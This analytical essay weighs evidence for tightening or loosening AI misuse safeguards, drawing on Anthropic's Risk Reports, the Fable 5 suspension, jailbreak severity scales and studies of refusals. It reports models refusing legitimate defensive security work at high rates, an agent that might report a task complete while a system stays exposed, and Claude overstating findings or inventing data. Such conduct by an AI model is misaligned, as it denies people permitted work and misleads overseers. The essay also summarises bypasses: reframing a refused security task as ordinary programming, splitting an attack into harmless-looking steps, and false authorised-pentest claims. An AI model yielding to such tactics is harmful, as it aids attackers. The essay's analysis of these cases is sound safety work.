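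If a hidden safeguard does harm h to each harmless request it affects, and a visible one does harm v to each but affects k times as many, the hidden safeguard is better for honest users only if h < k × v. For example, if the visible safeguard blocks five times as many harmless requests, a silently weakened answer must do less harm than five visible refusals. That could be true for a curious student, but it is unlikely for a research team that spends months building on the answer.

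This calculation leaves out people who get normal answers but can't be sure they did. If the 0.03% were spread evenly, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. The real chance would be far lower for a novelist and probably much higher for an AI researcher. Because users get no notice when an answer is weakened, any researcher with a surprising result would have to consider whether the safeguard had caused it.

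The secrecy also offered less protection once Anthropic had publicly described the safeguard. A careful user could give the same task to another company's model and compare the answers, or test the code. People who didn't check would be most likely to be misled, and many of them would be honest.

After the protests, Anthropic apologised and made the blocks visible. If Anthropic was right that visible blocks have to be broader, they now interrupt more harmless work. Users knew what share of traffic the hidden blocks affected. If they had the same figure for the visible ones, they could judge whether the change was worthwhile.

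Disclosure worked here in that critics learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's own document and got it changed. But the system card's general warning that some answers might be weaker was no substitute for notifying individual users, because nobody could tell which answers were affected.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in February 2026 to cover what system cards leave out. It plans one every three to six months. Each report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, and considers whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic estimates both how much risk it adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

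This regular format lets readers see when the company changes its mind. The table compares the February ratings with those in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), as thezvi describes them.

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
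| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

The risk labels are hard to check because, as thezvi notes, no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium". The estimates behind them can be more useful. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic considered well-resourced groups that might try to make something much worse than COVID-19. It estimated a 1% to 10% chance that each group tries, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

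Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so "low" includes very different levels of risk. Anthropic also says that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of its range is an annual chance of about 0.2%, so if the catastrophe were ten times as damaging as COVID-19, the expected damage would be about twice as high as in that example.

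Because Anthropic gave its assumptions instead of just calling the risk "low", critics can dispute them one at a time. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's estimate of the chance of an attempt is too low if the groups include large countries that expect to succeed, and that its estimate of the chance of use is far too low, especially for accidents. If both were three times as high, the overall risk would be nine times as high.

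The August report also contains some disagreement and rejected alternatives, though mainly on risks other than misuse. On automated research, Anthropic admits that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", but this doesn't help readers much without the competing estimates or the reasons for them. On misalignment, the company explains that its arguments probably still supported calling the risk "very low", but that it chose "low" because of recent incidents and greater uncertainty.

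Anthropic is more specific about what might change its view of automated research. One of its tests, CoBench, measures the share of past technical problems inside the company that a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model scored 62.8%. Readers can track this score over time, even if they doubt that the test measures the right thing.

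Cybersecurity is not one of the Risk Report's main threat models. As thezvi understands it, Anthropic's reason is that cyberattacks are less likely to be catastrophic by themselves. That may justify giving them less space, but the report is where Anthropic explains its judgements most fully, and it does not cover the cybersecurity decisions that determine which requests Fable 5 passes to a weaker model and who qualifies for each access tier.

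Alongside the Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. It calls these "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", rather than firm commitments. In April it marked two goals as complete, including an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can learn that the company wrote this report, but not whether the safeguards improved.

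Anthropic's goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks is a more useful measure because it compares results. But according to thezvi, the August Risk Report shows that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do. A company could therefore beat its bounty participants and still be unprepared for the best outside attackers.

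### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The August report also disclosed a serious failure. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any of these conversations. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

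The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached the systems that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to examine the traffic later.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors" (CB-1 is its category for known chemical and biological weapons). It added that before April an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance to test the model's safeguards.

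In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections and rated the risk from known weapons as very low. But tens of thousands of people had an exemption that Anthropic did not know it had given them. According to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised the February rating to "low".

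After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Anthropic looked closely at the remaining 62 and found no clear malicious use.

This is reassuring about obvious misuse, but it is weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who might ask for help with research that looks legitimate. An automated review could miss such requests, just as a narrow classifier would. And if the review happens months after someone received an answer, the answer can't be taken back.

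Anthropic disclosed a second lapse from April. For about two weeks, a few contractors used several models, including Mythos Preview, without the biology classifiers, after finding a way to get a key that gave them direct access. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. That month, it was limiting Mythos Preview to selected companies because of the danger from attackers.

Anthropic concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely, which seems right. The February assessment depended on the classifiers running wherever Anthropic believed they were, and weighing the test results more carefully would not have corrected that mistake. One of the Roadmap's original goals was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to look for problems in them. This would help only if settings like this one could not switch off the records.

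Thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing failures it could have kept private, and considers the report moderately good news. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected the company to admit to so many. Developers that publish less may only look safer. If critics punished the most candid company hardest, the others would have a reason to disclose less.

### OpenAI's safety cases

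In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI said it had introduced a different kind of record called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It said it now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

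For misuse, a safety case could be very useful because it makes the company write down the assumptions it depends on. Consider the claim that a public model won't give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer might support it with three narrower claims:

1. The classifiers block nearly all dangerous requests.
2. Monitoring catches people who keep trying.
3. Both systems cover every route by which people can reach the model.

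Anthropic's published test results mostly concern the first claim. The third claim did not hold for its contractor traffic. If the company had needed evidence for that claim in February, someone might have listed the routes and found that nobody had checked the feedback platforms.

Some of what OpenAI published in November is specific enough to test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company built a control system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. An outside auditor could give the order and time the response. Other parts are vaguer, such as OpenAI's statement that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording doesn't specify when the group must be involved or what happens if it objects.

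In September, OpenAI outlined a plan to use safety cases when training new models. Thezvi doubted the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried it out. How well outsiders can judge the safety cases depends largely on whether OpenAI publishes them or shows them to independent reviewers, because a description of the process wouldn't reveal a weak argument.

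### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has let outsiders examine part of its reasoning in detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR used a version of the report that included five passages absent from the public one, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, which could reveal doubts that the final report leaves out. METR tries to mark where this private evidence affected its conclusions.

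METR's November review of the August report also concerned automated research. Neither review focused on biology, where the classifier gap occurred. Anthropic's policy now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review of an entire Risk Report. Thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

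Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the August report, gave it access to internal documents and published the result. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the model called the report mostly candid but raised three criticisms: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a system for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. The company accepted the criticisms as fair.

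A model trained by Anthropic can't replace an independent reviewer, but these criticisms are useful because outsiders had no way to discover the missing incident. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold it, such as security or privacy, but it could still let an outside reviewer read the details and publish an opinion on whether they change the overall rating.

Comparisons between companies show that some of the evidence doesn't exist. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed only one uplift trial with human participants, which was Anthropic's. Readers of the other six companies' documents had no such results to check, however openly those companies described their tests.

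Checks on whether a company follows its own policy can also miss important failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of some others. It was right to admit this, but a similar review of deadlines and methods would not have detected a classifier that was switched off. A fairly simple check would have been to take a request that the classifier should block, send it through every route into the model, and see whether an answer came back.

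## What evidence justifies tightening safeguards?

Developers tighten safeguards when they find a route into a model on which a safeguard doesn't run, when they get new results about what the model can do, when someone bypasses a safeguard that was running, and when they catch someone misusing the model. Sending a test request through every route can reveal such a gap. These four kinds of evidence differ in strength, and blocking more requests is the right response to only some of them.

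### Four kinds of evidence

A new capability result raises the estimate of L, the loss if the model answers a harmful request, which lowers the blocking threshold. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had stronger cyber capabilities (*System Card*, 2026). But a capability result doesn't show that anyone will attempt an attack or that the existing safeguards would fail to stop it. It justifies a precaution while the developer tests the safeguards. After that, the developer should give the test results more weight than the capability result.

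A bypass shows that a safeguard misses some requests it should stop, but the existence of a bypass is weak evidence for tightening the safeguard, since strong and weak safeguards both have them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The best remedy for a bypass is usually to retrain the classifier on the new technique, because lowering the blocking threshold also blocks unrelated benign requests.

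The cost of finding a way around a model's safeguards helps show whether they need tightening. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports this cost for four models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,500 attacks against each model, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The $58 result gives xAI a strong reason to tighten its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI can conclude only that their safeguards withstand known techniques, because a skilled attacker could invent a new one.

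Observed misuse is the best evidence that a threat is real, because it shows that someone has tried. But developers often discover it only after the harm has occurred, and a few cases don't show how common misuse is.

A gap in applying an existing safeguard is the strongest evidence that something needs fixing. When Anthropic discovered that its biology classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations, it did not need an estimate of L to decide that they should. Closing such a gap also has little effect on honest users, since it only applies a rule the company has already adopted, but the gap doesn't justify a stricter rule.

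### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said that his team had tested the model and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

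The US government acted after hearing about a different bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that followed between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

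By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered people abroad and non-citizens in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

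Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company's announcement doesn't include how much more often, so programmers can't weigh the added protection against the added interruptions. The 99% figure also covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

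### What the participants said

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

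A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. These accounts can both be true, since the officials could have spent hours on the phone and still set a short final deadline. The claim that Amodei refused to withdraw the model comes from the government's side.

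An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. It's unclear whether the government asked Amazon to test Fable 5 or the company did so on its own.

Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. If that was right, officials had a much stronger case, because they had evidence of misuse as well as a bypass. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

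The most detailed public assessment came from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the findings, and *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her conclusion that they involved "capabilities defenders need". Willison (2026) reproduces her description of the test, in which the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but did related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

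Moussouris had relevant expertise and had read the report, which few outsiders could do. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes. But Anthropic, an interested party, chose to show her the report, and one expert's opinion obtained this way is not equivalent to an open review.

### How much the bypass added

Anthropic tested whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. By its account, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 also found the flaws described in the report. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from attackers.

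This is good evidence that the outputs in the report added almost no risk, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Flaws that are already public, or that researchers have planted for a test, may be easy for many models to find. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether the same technique would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that those models miss.

A better test would apply the technique to code containing flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 still refused or missed those flaws, Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would be much more convincing. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report. Anthropic also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards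 and found both extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

The UK institute's jailbreak was arguably a more serious warning than Amazon's. It got answers that the testers considered malicious, and it sometimes worked across several steps. Anthropic had disclosed this result and knew about it when it released the model. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the result influenced the government's decision.

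### Did the evidence justify the response?

Officials had reason to take a small bypass seriously because the safeguards were almost all that separated the public from Mythos 5's capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not passed Mythos's level of capability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The difference in capability would explain why the government did not use export controls on that model at the time.

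On 12 June, officials may also not have known that weaker models could do the same things. This matters because the case for suspending the model depends on q, the chance that a bypass gives attackers a dangerous new ability. Let H be the expected harm per day if it does, and C the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the model is worthwhile if q × H > C, or q > C/H. If C were $50 million and H were $500 million, to use invented numbers, the government should suspend the model if q is above 10%.

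A cautious official could reasonably have put q above 10% on the first evening. Once tests showed that many older models could produce the same results, q should have fallen sharply. Running the same code through a few other models needn't take long, so this reasoning might justify a suspension of a few days. A 19-day suspension is much harder to justify, unless the government had unpublished evidence of misuse.

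The order also didn't match the evidence. Restricting access by nationality would have left Americans free to use the bypass. The suspicion about a Chinese-linked group would better explain the focus on foreigners, but Anthropic already prohibited access from within China. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was not by itself a reason to restrict Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions another reported concern, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. That would be a reason to tighten control over who could use Mythos 5, but it has little to do with the Amazon report.

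The suspension took the models away from defenders as well as attackers. The Homeland Security Newswire article argues that the restrictions risked wasting a brief chance to repair US networks before adversaries got similar tools. British politicians complained that hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

The government could have asked for a narrower remedy, such as blocking the reported technique while keeping the model available. Sacks's account suggests that officials asked for a fix first. If so, Anthropic might have avoided the suspension by temporarily tightening the classifier, even though it considered the bypass minor. Anthropic mainly objected to the precedent, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. FAR.AI's later results give this argument some support, since two leading models had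 much more serious weaknesses than the one in the Amazon report.

A severe response to a weak finding can also reduce the evidence available. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Developers and outside testers would then find fewer problems early enough to fix them.

The evidence for the new classifier was also weak. By Anthropic's own analysis, the reported technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company therefore made coding more frustrating for honest users to block something it believed was harmless. That may have been worth doing to get the model back, but the security benefit was probably small.

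### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In mid-June, the White House and Anthropic started working on shared criteria, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian account of Politico's reporting. Both sides had reportedly accepted that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents.

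Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It combines four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
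- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

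The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to block it, or if it became more dangerous when combined with another finding.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a database attack that anyone could copy from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

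Anthropic has not published a score for the Amazon report, but the public facts are enough for a rough one.

| Measure | Evidence from the June report | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | 0, so scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Low, but above 0 |
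| Ease of weaponization | The prompts were simple, but the researchers also needed several manual steps | Low to middling |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but a description was public within days | 0 at first, then the maximum |

The result depends almost entirely on the score for capability gain. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, that score would rise and the other three would start to affect the result. Nobody has tested this, so two honest assessors could give the same jailbreak very different levels if they disagreed about what the test would show.

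The discoverability score could have gone from 0 to the maximum in less than a week without any change to the model. The public argument over the suspension helped spread the technique. Anthropic's draft treats a technique that is very easy to find as if it were public, so an assessor could also argue that the jailbreak deserved the maximum from the start because the prompts were so simple.

Capability gain can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for a single decision, but it also lets one developer's weak safeguards lower the scores for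 jailbreaks of everyone else's models. For example, a developer can call a jailbreak of its own model harmless if attackers can get the same help from another model for $58.

CNAS proposed a different set of measures five days before Fable 5's return. It would score how dangerous the abilities a jailbreak unlocks are, how many kinds of request it works on, how widely it could spread, and how deep it goes. Depth ranges from getting a single answer to working throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. The UK institute's jailbreak scores higher on depth than Amazon's, in which people did much of the later work. CNAS also wants the government to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Following that order in June would have produced the most useful evidence before the suspension.

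The cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that jailbreak scores could have the same problem as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used those ratings to decide how quickly to repair flaws, even though the basic score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or how important the affected computer is. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates.

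### What became of the scale

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with almost the same four measures. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework's aim as a common method for judging attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, so the scale now has support beyond Anthropic and its original partners, but companies still control it.

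Each measure in a framework for grading AI jailbreaks now runs from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The severity score combines capability gain and scope, and the likelihood score combines ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. A scope of 3 means the technique works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned.

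Capability gain still matters most, so the Amazon report would probably get the lowest rating here too. But the Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

Anthropic had started using the scale's terms by September, when it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out one at the next level down, which would still be serious. Developers would give readers a better idea of how well their safeguards work if they reported the number of jailbreaks at each level and how hard testers had looked.

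### Misuse that companies have caught

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers had pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

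Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for such activity. These responses fit the evidence well, because detecting an attack split across many requests requires monitoring them together. The attackers' false story about a security firm is also a reason to verify such claims before relaxing a safeguard. The case gives less support to blocking every request that mentions security testing, since that would mostly affect genuine security professionals.

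The campaign is strong evidence that capable groups will try to use these models, but it doesn't show how much the model helped the attackers. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without the model, more slowly or with more staff. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, so the attackers had to check its work.

In September 2026, Anthropic blocked a group of researchers from using Claude after their behaviour raised alarms, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The bioweapon research was only suspected, and legitimate research on dangerous pathogens can look very similar to weapons work. If Anthropic was wrong, one group of scientists lost a useful tool. Tightening its classifiers for everyone would have restricted many other biologists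 because of its suspicion about a few people.

Banning the users is therefore usually the better first response to a single case, provided they can appeal. A broader change makes more sense if the case reveals a method that others could copy, as the espionage campaign did.

### Misuse that nobody detects

Reported cases include only misuse that someone detected. A company that catches five attackers probably had about ten if its monitoring detects half of them, and about 100 if it detects only 5%.

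An increase in reported misuse can mean that misuse has grown or that monitoring has improved. The cases that companies catch may also be unrepresentative, because careless attackers are easier to notice than patient ones who make their requests look like ordinary research. Attackers who use another company's model, or run an open one on their own computers, won't appear in a developer's records.

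Finding no misuse can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, recognises misuse perfectly and finds none. It can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but 10 million conversations could still include up to about 3,000 harmful ones.

Developers can estimate how many attackers they miss by asking testers to behave like attackers without telling the monitoring staff. Suppose 50 testers do this and the staff catch 20 of them, or 40%. If the staff also caught eight real attackers in the same period, there were probably about 20 real attackers in total, 12 of whom went unnoticed. This estimate assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers, and it will be too low if they are better at hiding.

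## What evidence justifies loosening safeguards?

Users complain when a safeguard blocks them, but attackers who get useful answers don't report them, so developers hear about excessive strictness long before they hear about missed attacks. Complaints and refusal counts show only the burden a safeguard puts on users. To justify loosening it, a developer also needs evidence that answering more requests will do little harm. For example, it might have a better classifier, show that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, or point to a long record without misuse.

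### What strictness costs defenders

The most detailed measurement of how often models refuse legitimate security work comes from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests that the defenders made to language models. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. All the defenders had permission to do this work, so every refusal was a false positive.

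In tests of three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack, but none about reading system logs.

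These refusals compound when a task has several steps. At the average rates, an AI agent that had to analyse malware and then harden the system would get through both steps only about 37% of the time, if the refusals were independent. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could report the task as complete while the system is still exposed.

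The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. But these figures imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words. Refusing those at the ordinary rate would have prevented about 23 of the 291 refusals. Attack vocabulary therefore explains few of the refusals, even though it strongly predicts whether a single request is refused. A request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than attack words and claims of permission did, scoring 0.827 against 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

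*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) found that models refused defenders more often when they mentioned having permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing those phrases cut the rate to 13.7%. However, the researchers rewrote prompts that the models had refused, and the models might have answered some of them on a second try anyway, so part of the improvement could be chance.

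The models' suspicion also has some basis. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a pro-Chinese group's agent, which accepted a false claim that its operation was an authorised penetration test and then collected login details across the target's network. Anyone can type such a claim, so a developer that wants to help real defenders gets better evidence by vetting users.

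The contest data has other limits. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague answers as refusals. They looked at single exchanges, so they didn't measure how often a defender succeeded by asking again. The models date from before the broad classifiers that developers use now, so the 43.8% isn't an estimate for Fable 5 or Astra. Most importantly, the data contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much more help they would get if the models refused less.

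That last gap matters because a model can avoid all false positives by answering everything. Of the three earlier tests Campbell and colleagues mention, OR-Bench measures only excessive refusals, and CyberSecEval 2 measures false refusals on artificial security puzzles. FORTRESS measures both excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks, so it is a better template for a developer deciding whether to loosen a safeguard.

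A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm each refusal does. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused the forensic work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Bianco writes that this delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, and many companies would have struggled to do the same during an attack.

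Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse. If they also recorded how much time they lost to each refusal, developers could use that data to estimate B, the loss from blocking a benign request. At present B is often a guess, as is L, the loss from answering a harmful request, but B is much less uncertain.

### Fewer blocked biology questions

A better classifier is the strongest reason to loosen a safeguard, because the developer can answer more benign requests without answering more harmful ones. Anthropic made roughly this argument on 7 August 2026, when it replaced the classifier that had blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. In Anthropic's testing, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

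Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, describing benign uses in much more detail and asking experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and retested it.

The new version allows most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and gives doctors more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A patient could therefore see nearly all the fallbacks disappear, while a virologist could see almost no change. The safeguards also still block some everyday questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one user's joke that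 the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The 85% figure measures the benefit. On the risk, Anthropic reports only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%, and the company gives no catch rate for the old or the new classifier.

An 85% cut in the number of requests sent to the weaker model doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier lets through. Suppose the old classifier sent 100,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, ten of them harmful, and the new one sends 15,000. An excellent classifier would still send all ten harmful requests, while one that chose which requests to release at random would send only one or two. If even one more harmful request gets through each day, the change is worthwhile only if L is less than about 85,000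 times B.

Anthropic very probably did far better than random, since it built the new classifier to recognise benign topics. But it describes two changes. The company says the classifier is now better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end. Telling them apart better needn't let more harmful requests through, but moving the boundary shrinks the safety margin. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from each change.

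By August, the fallback model that answered blocked questions had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. To judge the whole change, a reader would need to know how much Fable 5 and its fallback together could help an attacker before and after it.

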